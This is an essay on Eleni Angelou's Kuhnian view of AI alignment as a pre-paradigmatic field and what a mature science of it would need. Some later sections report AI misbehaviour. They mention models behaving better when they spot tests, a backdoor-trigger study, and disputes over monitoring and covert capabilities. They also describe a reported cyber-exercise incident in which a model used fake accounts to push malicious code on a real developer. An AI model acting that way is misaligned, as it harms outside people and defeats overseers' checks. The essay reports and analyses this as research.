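# Eleni Angelou on AI alignment as a pre-paradigmatic field and what a mature science of it would need

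## Eleni Angelou's writings and the ideas she takes from Thomas Kuhn

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Some alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a science matures when its researchers adopt a common model of good work, which he called a paradigm. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers do not yet share concepts, methods or standards.

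Eleni Angelou is a philosopher of science who has argued since 2022 that AI alignment is a pre-paradigmatic field. She has also tried to explain what it would need to mature and why that matters. She treats alignment as the central problem of AI safety and often uses the two terms interchangeably.

### Angelou and her texts

Angelou is a PhD candidate in philosophy at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, and she came to AI from the philosophy of science. In her CV, Angelou (2023) lists a degree in history and philosophy of science from the University of Athens, an undergraduate thesis on laws of nature, and a reading group on Kuhn's *Structure* that she organised there in 2019–2020. According to her academic page, she was a Winter Fellow from January to April 2026 at GovAI, which researches AI governance, and worked there on policy for safely automating AI research. Since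 May 2026 she has been a Research Manager at MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers.

Six of Angelou's texts are relevant to whether alignment is a science. Most appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, or on the EA Forum, a similar forum for the effective altruism movement.

- *Alignment's phlogiston*, 18 August 2022: a short post that compares alignment with alchemy.
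- *Who ordered alignment's apple?*: a post on the part intuition plays in scientific discovery.
- *There is no royal road to alignment*, 18 September 2022: a post on whether philosophy can speed up research.
- A paper for a graduate seminar in philosophy of science, from around the end of 2022, which she posted on the EA Forum: her application of Kuhn to AI safety.
- *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, May 2024: an essay on explaining the behaviour of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.
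- *Artificial Intelligence Safety as an Emerging Paradigm*, 2025: a chapter in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a volume that Steven S. Gouveia edited.

Angelou hedges several of these writings. She labels the phlogiston post a "quick and dirty reaction" to another writer's claim, and adds that she would not trust anyone who broke scientific revolutions down into a series of discoveries. She describes the royal road post as "tentative thoughts" and doubts that its main idea will help anybody. The seminar paper, where she works through Kuhn at length, was a work in progress when she posted it. Still, she kept the Kuhnian frame for a published chapter about three years later, so the early hedging does not mean that she was only experimenting with the idea.

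### Kuhn's account of how a science develops

Kuhn thought that sciences pass through the same stages in the same order. Chemistry was one of his main examples, and Angelou draws her own comparison from it.

*Paradigm Shift*, an encyclopedia entry on Kuhn's idea (De Benedetto, 2026), describes an early, immature period in which several schools coexist and share almost no theory, law, model or method. Angelou places the alchemists in this period. They agreed on their goals, which were the philosophers' stone, eternal youth and a way to turn one metal into another, but by her account they were deeply confused about their methods and their chances of success. A shared goal therefore does not make a paradigm, which matters for alignment because people there also roughly agree on what they want.

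Then somebody produces a result so successful that everyone in the field starts to work from it. Kuhn defines paradigms as "accepted examples of actual scientific practice", each of which combines a law, a theory, applications and instruments. Students learn the field by learning the example. In Angelou's metaphor, the first paradigm is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from things as they burned. No such substance exists, but the theory gave chemists a single account of burning and the rusting of metals. Angelou suggests that alignment may have to find its phlogiston before its oxygen, which implies that a first paradigm can be both false and useful. A reader who replied to *Alignment's phlogiston* dated the birth of chemistry as a science later, to the discovery of the composition of air, oxidation and the conservation of mass.

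In *Who ordered alignment's apple?*, Angelou guesses that such a result would come from intuition. She imagines a baseball player who catches fly balls without being able to explain how, and who misses more of them once his coach makes him follow an explicit technique. She expects insights about alignment to come as the player's good catches did, without an explicit technique, and thinks some researchers have already had small ones. In Kuhn's terms, such an insight is at most a candidate for a paradigm, and becomes one when other people build on it.

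Once they do, research becomes what Kuhn calls normal science. Researchers extend the theory to new cases, make measurements more precise and run confirmatory experiments, without questioning the paradigm. Kuhn compares this work to solving puzzles. A puzzle, in his sense, is a problem that researchers working within the paradigm can assume has a solution, and they have rules for what counts as one. A jigsaw meets this definition, but Kuhn says that curing cancer does not, because there may be no cure.

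Angelou calls the alignment problem a puzzle in the opening paragraph of her seminar paper. It did not meet Kuhn's definition of a puzzle, at least not yet, because nobody could guarantee that it had a solution and, by her own description of the field in 2022, researchers had no established standards for judging proposed solutions.

Normal science eventually turns up anomalies, which are results that researchers cannot fit into the paradigm. For example, metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning means losing phlogiston. A few anomalies do little harm, but when they accumulate, the field can enter a crisis. If a rival paradigm then wins over enough researchers, the crisis ends in a revolution. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier explained combustion by oxygen. He and his followers also introduced a new concept of the chemical element, made the conservation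 of mass a basic principle and made precise weighing routine. According to De Benedetto, there is usually a confused period in which both paradigms have supporters and neither dominates. Normal science then resumes under the new paradigm.

In a 2026 talk to the University of Oxford's Jowett Society, the speaker disputed this reading of the history, arguing that the evidence did settle which theory to choose because only one theory accounted for it in detail, and that the Chemical Revolution therefore fails to support Kuhn's account. If the speaker is right, chemistry still illustrates the order of the stages but is poor evidence for what Kuhn said about the last of them. This is a smaller problem for Angelou than for Kuhn, because her argument about alignment rests mostly on the early move from rival schools to a first shared paradigm.

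Incommensurability also belongs to the last stage. Angelou thinks people commonly misunderstand the term, which means that paradigms lack a common measure. Her example is the word "mass". In Newton's mechanics mass is conserved, whereas in Einstein's relativity mass and energy convert into each other. A physicist who moves from the older theory to the newer one therefore uses the same word for a different concept, and the two vocabularies can't be translated term by term. Angelou adds that people can still compare the theories, and that some terms keep their meaning through a revolution.

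De Benedetto distinguishes differences of meaning from differences of method, where the standards for good work change. Chemists who believed in phlogiston accepted qualitative and rather vague accounts of how substances change, while Lavoisier wanted the masses before and after to balance. Angelou applies only the idea of differences of meaning to AI. She thinks "agency" and "intelligence" may mean something different in a future science of AI safety from what they meant to researchers in the older, symbolic tradition of AI.

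### How theory shapes what researchers see

Kuhn believed that a change of paradigm changes more than vocabulary. He compared it to drawings in which a viewer sees first one figure and then another, without controlling when the switch happens. He had experienced something similar while studying Aristotle's *Physics*. Its ideas suddenly fit together differently for him, and Aristotle seemed a very good physicist, though of a sort Kuhn had never thought possible.

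Angelou pairs Kuhn with Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher who argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what observers see depends on the theory they hold. Philosophers call this theory-ladenness. Hanson illustrated it with an example from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, which Angelou quotes in full.

An experimenter is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools. A visitor to the laboratory sees the spools, an electric cell, silk-covered copper wire, small cups of mercury, and an iron bar with a mirror on it. When the experimenter pushes metal pins into small openings, the bar swings and the mirror throws a band of light that moves back and forth along a scale. The visitor would suppose that the experimenter is studying the swinging of the bar. If the visitor asked what the light has to do with resistance, the experimenter would recommend taking a course in electricity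 to understand the connection.

The visitor and the physicist are looking at the same band of light, but only the physicist can read a resistance from it, because he knows the theory that links the spools to the bar's motion. Angelou concludes that people who join a paradigm learn both what to attend to and what to block out.

Without that training, alignment researchers can disagree about how to interpret the same evidence. Suppose a language model gives its user a false statement that happens to help it finish a task. One researcher calls this deception, while another sees the sort of text that the model's training made likely and thinks the word "deception" adds nothing. They agree on what the transcript says, and more transcripts may not resolve their disagreement, since each will interpret the new ones the same way. Angelou discusses a closely related problem in *The Intentional Stance,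 LLMs Edition*, where she observes that researchers already talk about models in terms of beliefs and goals but lack a theoretical framework to justify it.

### Her main thesis

The seminar paper's central claim is that solving the alignment problem requires, among other things, that AI safety reach the stage of normal science.

Angelou's thesis is much stronger than the claim that the field is immature. Someone could accept that alignment is immature and still expect engineers to solve it by trying things and keeping what works, without ever agreeing on a theory. Engineers used steam engines to pump water out of mines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of thermodynamics. To defend her thesis, Angelou has to maintain that alignment cannot be solved this way.

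Angelou comes closest to explaining why alignment needs a theory first in *There is no royal road to alignment*. She writes that when theory does not come first, people are doing engineering and not science. She then classes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across the board) as engineering and the effort to build it safely as science, but she doesn't show that the safety effort needs a theory first. In the same post, her best answer to how to speed up research is to do more empirical work, and she ends by conceding that philosophy offers no way around it. A reader could fairly conclude that the experiments should come now and the paradigm later, if there is to be one.

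The thesis also assumes that alignment is enough like older sciences for their history to be a guide, and Angelou gives an argument for this assumption. She suggests that a problem seems unique to the people working on it, much as everyone feels their own self is unique until they hear other people describe theirs. Compared with other episodes in the history of science, alignment might turn out to be less peculiar than it seems to its researchers. She allows for one difference, which is that researchers in 2022 could not observe the advanced systems their work was about.

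Kuhn's work supports Angelou's argument less than her frequent use of it might suggest. He described how sciences have developed, and did not claim that practical problems have to wait for a mature science. Angelou acknowledges that he also did not think a move from one paradigm to another brings science closer to the truth. A community can settle on phlogiston and do normal science with it for decades. Chemists could tolerate that error, but alignment researchers who agreed on a wrong account of their systems might approve a dangerous system, and be more confident about it than they are now. Reaching normal science would therefore not be enough, and Angelou calls it only "one requirement".

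The stakes described in the seminar paper, including possible human extinction, explain why a solution is urgent, but they do not show that normal science is the only way to get one. The paper makes a better case for the weaker claim that common concepts and standards would make a solution more likely, because researchers could check and build on each other's results. The steam engine is not a counterexample to this weaker claim.

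## How to judge whether alignment is still pre-paradigmatic

In her seminar paper, Angelou describes three difficulties of the pre-paradigmatic phase and gives evidence from 2022 that alignment had all of them. To judge whether it still does, one can ask whether researchers have a way to choose between research directions, whether they understand their own subject, and whether the field has its own institutions.

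### The three checks in 2022

Without a paradigm, or at least an obvious candidate for one, every research agenda looks about equally promising. Angelou counted three main directions in 2022 and thought it highly controversial whether any of them would qualify as a paradigm by itself:

- Assistance games: the AI has to help a person whose goals it doesn't know in advance, and learns those goals from what the person does.
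- Agent foundations: researchers model agents mathematically, hoping to predict and control future systems.
- Prosaic alignment: researchers try to align systems built with existing machine learning methods.

Angelou's examples of prosaic alignment were all theoretical proposals by Paul Christiano and his collaborators. One of them, "eliciting latent knowledge", concerns how to make a model report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published work on RLHF for language models by the middle of 2022. Angelou says her list is not exhaustive, but the omission matters because RLHF was the closest thing the field had to a commonly used method.

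On understanding, Angelou writes that most researchers "tend to be fundamentally confused about their field". Her evidence is *The Plan* (2021), a post in which the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes to start by clearing up "our fundamental confusions about agency", or what it takes for something to pursue goals. This is weak evidence for a claim about most researchers, because Wentworth was describing his own plan and works in a part of the field that exists to study what agents are. Angelou says that people with other agendas admit to the same confusion, but she doesn't name any.

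Confusion among researchers doesn't by itself show that a field is pre-paradigmatic, because researchers in mature sciences can be confused too. Kuhn quotes a 1925 letter in which the physicist Wolfgang Pauli complained that physics was terribly confused and wished he had become a film comedian instead. Physics already had a paradigm at the time, but that paradigm was in crisis.

Kuhn observed that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually appear when a group first accepts a single paradigm. Following him, Angelou found that AI safety had no peer-reviewed journals, regular conferences, university courses or professorships, and no rigid definition of who counted as an AI safety scientist. She qualifies the claim about courses in a footnote, because Stanford had just introduced one on alignment and listed an advanced one for spring 2023. She also cites an estimate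 from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on AI safety, some of them not doing strictly scientific work. Angelou took the number as a sign that the field was growing, though it also shows that the field was small.

### Archaeology, alchemy and phlogiston

Angelou wrote *Alignment's phlogiston* in response to Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had compared alignment with historical sciences such as archaeology. The comparison is appealing because alignment researchers in 2022 couldn't experiment on the advanced systems they were worried about, just as archaeologists can't experiment on a society that no longer exists.

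Angelou replies that the comparison with archaeology implies either that alignment is not pre-paradigmatic or that archaeology is not a mature science, and she thinks both are false. Archaeologists share a view of how to study their subject, and she doubts that the average archaeologist would say they are fundamentally confused about it.

Angelou's dilemma doesn't follow, because two fields can both depend on indirect evidence while only one is mature. Shimi could be right about the evidence and Angelou about the maturity. Archaeologists have also disagreed about method more than she suggests. In the 1960s Lewis Binford and his allies wanted archaeologists to test general hypotheses as natural scientists do, and in the 1980s Ian Hodder and others rejected that approach. But both camps excavated layer by layer and relied on radiocarbon dates. A narrower version of Angelou's point therefore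 holds, because archaeologists share techniques and standards of evidence even when they disagree about what their finds mean. Alignment researchers in 2022 had far fewer shared techniques and standards.

Angelou prefers the comparison with alchemy because the alchemists shared aims but had confused methods, and because they were looking for something that didn't exist yet and would transform human life if they found it. She adds that she isn't accusing alignment researchers of mysticism.

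Alignment most resembles alchemy in having a shared aim but no agreed method. The analogy is less fair to the alchemists' practical knowledge. Distillations' *The Language of Alchemy* raises the possibility that they knew more chemistry than they get credit for. Their obscure language could hide a working recipe. For example, a seventeenth-century alchemist who wrote as Eirenaeus Philalethes, and whom Isaac Newton admired, described his ingredients as a "Chaos or Spirit" and a "fiery Dragon".

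A more serious problem with the analogy is that chemists never found the philosophers' stone or the secret of eternal youth. Their science matured while they gave up those aims and asked questions they could answer, such as what air is made of. Angelou notices that the alchemists' agenda changed as the science matured, but she doesn't discuss what a similar change would mean for alignment. If alignment researchers switched to an easier question, they might develop a mature science by Kuhn's standards and still not know how to make a powerful AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

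Phlogiston was useful because it connected many phenomena, so an equivalent for alignment would do the same. According to the science writer Philip Ball, chemists used phlogiston to explain burning, acidity, respiration, chemical reactivity and plant growth. The geologist James Hutton proposed a phlogiston cycle, in which plants took up a kind of fixed sunlight and some of it ended up underground as coal.

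Alignment's equivalent of phlogiston would be a single idea that explained several problems researchers now study separately. Suppose someone proposed that one hidden property of language models explains why they flatter their users, exploit mistakes in how developers score them, and sometimes behave better during tests. If researchers could estimate this property in any model, they would know what to measure and could recognise a result that didn't fit, even if the theory were wrong. Chemists could treat the weight that metals gain in burning as an anomaly only because they had a theory that it contradicted.

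A wrong theory can also be hard to get rid of. Ball thinks phlogiston was difficult to discredit because it was so nearly right, a mirror image of the oxygen theory.

The commenter who credited the Chemical Revolution rather than phlogiston thought that alignment's concepts had no firm grounding in theory or experiment, and that nobody had formulated some of the essential ones. As a wild guess, the commenter suggested that a law such as "conservation of interpretability" might one day do for alignment what the conservation of mass did for chemistry. Angelou could accept most of this, because she expected phlogiston only to bring researchers closer to oxygen. They disagree about whether chemistry was already a science when its main theory was false. Kuhn would say that it was, since a revolution needs an earlier paradigm to overthrow.

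Angelou hoped that tracing how alchemy became chemistry would help alignment researchers. That may be hard, because they can't simply copy the change if historians still dispute how it happened. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher Hasok Chang argues that no standard theory of scientific method can explain why European chemists would have switched to Lavoisier's theory suddenly and almost unanimously. He suggests that the usual history may be wrong, and Ball, drawing on Chang's work, says the change was less clean and abrupt than people assume.

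### The same checks in 2025 and 2026

The institutions have changed most. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) invited papers for a special track on alignment at its January 2026 conference in Singapore. It had also run a track at the previous conference and given those papers their own issue of the proceedings. One of the three chairs for 2026 was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-authored the paper Angelou had cited on assistance games.

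Reviewers for the 2026 track had to judge whether each paper engaged with previous approaches to its problem and with relevant methods from the field. They could hardly have done this without the published body of work that Angelou found missing in 2022. In the manuscript *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a large and rapidly growing number of publications in empirical alignment research alone.

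A track at a general AI conference is weaker evidence of a mature field than a dedicated conference or journal would be. AAAI's stated aim was to put alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", which suggests they didn't yet have that standing. Institutions are also only indirect evidence of a paradigm. Kuhn said that the two usually arrive together, but money and public concern can lead to a conference track before researchers agree on a paradigm.

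Researchers can form a cohesive community without agreeing on what their field covers, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a good example in *What Is AI Safety?*. They think AI safety is clearly a discipline, by which they mean a recognisably cohesive community of researchers studying a subject, but they report no consensus on what makes a topic part of it. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This would include research on privacy, bias and misinformation, which many safety researchers treat as marginal or as part of another field.

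Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safety" has widened. They start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms, including some to mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is progress, but they say no clear consensus has emerged about what a safe AI system is.

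Both papers are about safety, which is broader than alignment. People can disagree about whether privacy research counts as AI safety and still agree on how to align a language model. But the papers do undermine Angelou's habit of using the two terms interchangeably, because a field whose central problem is alignment is much narrower than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini want.

Alignment researchers have narrowed their methods more than their questions. AAAI's list of topics runs from reward modelling and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to governance and superintelligence, without ranking them by priority. But Dung calls RLHF the dominant technique in practice for aligning large language models. Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status by being "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems" that researchers in the field consider acute. RLHF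 has a good claim to that status if the acute problem is making a chatbot helpful and inoffensive. Its claim is much weaker if the acute problem is controlling a system more capable than its supervisors, because people may not be able to judge the answers they are ranking.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* takes the view in its title, but reports that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to a solution. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Scientists in a mature field also dispute whether a problem is solved, but they usually have agreed standards for settling it. Alignment researchers agree on some techniques but not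 on what would count as success, so the result of this check has only partly changed.

There is less sign of change in how well researchers understand their subject, though the evidence is still thin. In a 2026 paper for the Cognitive Science Society, *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, the authors write that alignment "remains poorly understood". Researchers say this about plenty of topics in mature sciences, and being unable to explain something is different from being confused about what one is studying. Dung gives better evidence, because he identifies particular distinctions that are in trouble:

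- Alignment and capability. A system may fail because it pursues the wrong goal or because it lacks skill. In practice RLHF can improve both behaviour and test performance, which blurs the line.
- Outer and inner alignment. The first means specifying the right goal, and the second means getting the system to actually pursue it. Some researchers doubt that splitting the problem this way is useful.
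- Current and superhuman systems. Researchers dispute how far methods that work on the first will carry over to the second.

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, has a complaint similar to Wentworth's about agency. Its page *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the label to alignment in general and describes many of the group's own problems as removing confusion or finding definitions. It adds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems they want a paradigm for, which is close to Angelou's picture of the alchemists.

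### Objections to the diagnosis

Despite these conceptual problems, Dung argues that at least some strands of empirical alignment research are unified and distinctive enough for philosophers of science to investigate. Researchers in these strands share a set of techniques, test them, make general causal claims about them and build on each other's results.

His examples support this. RLHF was followed by constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against a written list of principles and AI feedback replaces much of the human ranking. Other researchers then tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and found that the stronger model outperformed its supervisor under some conditions. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard alignment techniques sometimes failed to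 remove the behaviour. This looks much like normal science, since the researchers took a known method and looked for its limits.

Angelou's best reply is that Dung finds this unity partly because he limits which research he considers. He sets aside work that depends on formal mathematics or conceptual argument, which excludes most of agent foundations. He also concedes that it's unclear whether even empirical alignment research has a unified subject matter. Philosophers can also learn from studying an immature science, as Kuhn did. Still, Dung's examples make it hard to defend a single verdict for the whole field, because empirical work on language models had moved well beyond what Angelou described in 2022, while work on agency had not obviously done so.

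An alignment researcher who is not an effective altruist raised a more hostile objection in a forum comment. This researcher had heard the whole field called pre-paradigmatic almost exclusively among effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and concluded that the label is better evidence about those movements than about the alignment problem. According to the comment, LessWrong readers rewarded posts about having no paradigm and seldom rewarded posts that picked one and used it to design something. Some funders wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gave researchers a reason never to leave that stage. People could also use the label as an excuse not to read anyone else's work.

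The origin of the label "pre-paradigmatic" doesn't make it false. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential figure in the rationalist movement, so it's unsurprising that discussion of the state of the field is concentrated in that movement. Researchers elsewhere have described similar disagreements without using Kuhn's word. For example, Fearnley and Habli at the University of York, who take their definition of safety from engineering, also found no consensus on a basic concept.

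The same commenter suggested that research directions such as agent foundations already have paradigms, each accepted within its own tribe. This is a weaker objection to Angelou than it sounds, because Kuhn accepted, in a postscript to the second edition of *Structure*, that the rival schools of an immature science have paradigms of a sort. He thought they lacked the kind that makes puzzle-solving possible.

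The point about incentives is harder to answer. If researchers gain readers or funding by saying they are confused, their claims of confusion are weaker evidence. This counts most against Angelou's use of Wentworth. It is also a reason to give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on how researchers describe themselves, such as whether they reuse each other's methods and accept the same tests of success.

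## What Angelou says a mature science of alignment must provide

In her seminar paper, Angelou lists nine things a paradigm would do for AI safety. She takes them from Kuhn and calls the exercise "experimenting with a future history of AI safety". She doesn't say what each would look like in alignment, so the examples in this list are not hers.

1. Train students to become researchers. Newcomers would learn the field from standard worked problems, as physics students learn mechanics from balls rolling down slopes. MATS and similar programmes already train people, but a paradigm would give them the same core to teach.
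2. Select the facts worth determining precisely and in many situations. Researchers would agree on what to measure in every new model, such as how much its behaviour changes when it can tell a test from real use.
3. Define the problems. Vague questions such as "is this model aligned?" would give way to narrower ones that rival groups state in the same terms.
4. Offer criteria for choosing problems. A funder could explain why one project deserves money and another doesn't without first taking sides between agent foundations and prosaic alignment.
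5. Guarantee stable solutions. Researchers would have good reason to expect that a problem has a solution, and that the solution will still work on the next, more capable model.
6. Supply methods and standards of solution. A developer and its critics could agree on a test and a pass mark beforehand, and then accept the result.
7. Aim at quantitative laws. One example would be a formula that relates how often a model deceives its users to the amount and kind of training it had.
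8. Make predictions. Researchers would say in advance how a new model will act in a situation unlike its training, and would be right more often than people who don't use the theory.
9. Give satisfactory explanations. An account of why a model misbehaved would also rule out the main rival accounts.

A community could meet some of these requirements just by agreeing to. Astrologers trained students and had standard problems, such as casting a horoscope, with rules for solving them. Kuhn still denied that astrology was a science, because a failed forecast gave astrologers no puzzle to work on. Angelou makes the related point that agreeing on rules and norms does not by itself give people a paradigm. Accurate predictions and stable solutions are therefore better evidence of maturity than shared training, since researchers can't get them by agreement alone.

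### Theoretical commitment

Angelou gives special attention to quantitative laws, which she thinks researchers cannot find without what Kuhn calls "theoretical commitment", a set of concepts and assumptions that they accept before they start measuring. Her examples include Boyle's law, that the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature have a constant product (*pV* = *k*), and Coulomb's law, that the force between two electric charges is proportional to *q*₁*q*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. Following Kuhn, she holds that Boyle and Coulomb needed such commitments to find their laws and did not simply collect measurements until a pattern appeared.

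Kuhn gives two examples of experiments that depended on earlier theoretical ideas. Boyle's experiments made sense only once people thought of air as an elastic fluid and could apply the existing theory of fluids at rest to it. Before Coulomb, people had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb knew to build a device that measured the force between point charges because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

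Alignment researchers may be in the same position as the people with the pan balances. If their count of how often models deceive users changes with every change of wording, they might need more data, or they might be measuring the wrong thing.

Still, these examples show only that measurement needs some theory, not that it needs a theory of the thing one wants to explain. In 1885 Johann Balmer fitted a formula to the measured wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Physicists knew enough about light to measure a wavelength, but nobody could explain the formula until Niels Bohr did in 1913. Alignment researchers might likewise find a law before they understand agency.

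Research on what AI systems can do already has a regularity of this sort. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the horizons themselves. The trend also covers only ability, and a similar trend for alignment would need an agreed measure of how reliably models pursue their developers' goals.

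### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

A dispute in October 2026 illustrates what happens without agreed measures. Angelou wrote her list almost four years earlier, so she did not apply it to this case herself.

The dispute concerned the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It had previously rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

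Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, and it considered it "very unlikely" that a model had severe, undetected misalignment across many situations. It supported this last claim with evidence from earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way it had trained these models, and an alignment assessment of them.

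Anthropic said each kind of evidence made hidden misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than its overall conclusion. Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they wouldn't all fail together. These might, because if models can recognise tests and behave better in them, that would undermine both the new assessment and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic listed this possibility among its limitations.

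In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

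Their main doubt is how much a good test result proves. Suppose every aligned model passes an assessment. If 5% of misaligned models would pass too, a pass divides the odds that a model is misaligned by 20. If 90% of misaligned models would pass, a pass lowers those odds by only a tenth. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers can misalign models on purpose and count how many pass, but the result applies to accidentally misaligned models only if they resemble the deliberately misaligned ones. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March in its review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

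Of the nine requirements, the one for methods and standards of solution is most clearly unmet. Anthropic and METR both thought the risk was low but disagreed about whether the evidence established it, and they had no accepted threshold for settling the disagreement. The requirement to make predictions is also hard to meet, because low risk that depends on models' limited ability may not last as they improve.

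Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the same gap across the industry. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra works with METR, so her agreement with its reviewers is not independent support.

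An incident from the summer of 2026 is relevant to the requirement to explain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they recognised the test.

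These explanations lead to different predictions. Better training should also improve behaviour in ordinary use, but a model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may not behave well elsewhere. Researchers can look for this difference by making tests harder to recognise. That makes the disagreement more like a puzzle than disputes over whether a model "really" deceives anyone, where both sides can expect the same behaviour.

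Some of the trouble comes from companies' control of the data rather than from immature science. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a relatively lightweight review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Pharmacology is a mature science, but regulators couldn't judge a drug if its maker kept the trial data to itself. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. A paradigm would give those scientists standards for judging the evidence, but it wouldn't make companies hand over the data.

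### Problems without solutions

The requirement that a paradigm guarantee stable solutions is also difficult because alignment may resemble curing cancer or designing a lasting peace. Kuhn did not count these pressing problems as puzzles, since they may have no solution. He compared them to a jigsaw made of pieces from two different boxes, which can't be used to test skill because it might defeat even the most ingenious person.

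Kuhn thought that a paradigm gives researchers a way to choose problems that they can assume are solvable as long as they accept the paradigm. He added that it can even cut them off from socially important problems that they cannot state in its terms. Alignment researchers could therefore meet Angelou's requirement by dropping the problem she cares about, much as chemists gave up looking for the philosophers' stone.

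Even if alignment is like curing cancer in this respect, research may still be worthwhile. Doctors have no general cure for cancer, but they now cure most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, which killed nearly every child who had it in the early 1960s. Oncologists also have plenty of normal science to do on particular cancers. Alignment researchers might similarly solve the problem for some systems and uses without finding a general solution. The analogy is less reassuring about timing, because AI developers can choose whether to build a system before anyone knows how to align it, while doctors don't choose whether cancer exists.

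A guarantee that a solution exists could also do harm, because developers who believed it would have less reason to hold back while researchers looked for the solution. It would be more useful to know which problems can be solved and which can't. Engineers learned from thermodynamics that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and that discovery was a mark of a mature science.

Alignment already has a modest result of this kind. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer people's preferences from their behaviour without making assumptions about how rational they are. A chess player who loses may have played badly or may have lost on purpose. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The result doesn't rule out assistance games, which depend on such inferences, but researchers who use them have to get their assumptions about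 people from something other than behaviour.

Angelou's requirement would be easier to defend if she asked for good reasons to think a problem is solvable and a way to find out when it isn't.

### Whether a mature science has to be unified

In the seminar paper, Angelou also writes that maturity entails "unity, clarity, and concreteness" in scientists' research agendas. She cites the philosopher Hibbert (2016), who presents the demand for unity as the received view in *What is an Immature Science?* and then rejects it.

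Angelou probably knew this. A footnote in *Alignment's phlogiston*, from a few months earlier, links to a paper which she says argues that "unity isn't necessary for a science to qualify as mature". She doesn't name the paper, but it is almost certainly Hibbert's, because the footnoted sentence closely follows Hibbert's description of a framework as a group's concepts, theories, goals, methods and standards of explanation. Angelou's seminar paper does not answer Hibbert's argument.

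Hibbert's main examples are psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Cognitive neuroscientists have used at least three definitions of "working memory", and brain scans often don't match the mental categories that psychologists use. On the received view, such disunity makes these sciences immature. But some philosophers think the causes at work in minds and societies are too complex for any single theory to explain. If they are right, unity is the wrong goal for psychology, and the received view offers no way to improve it.

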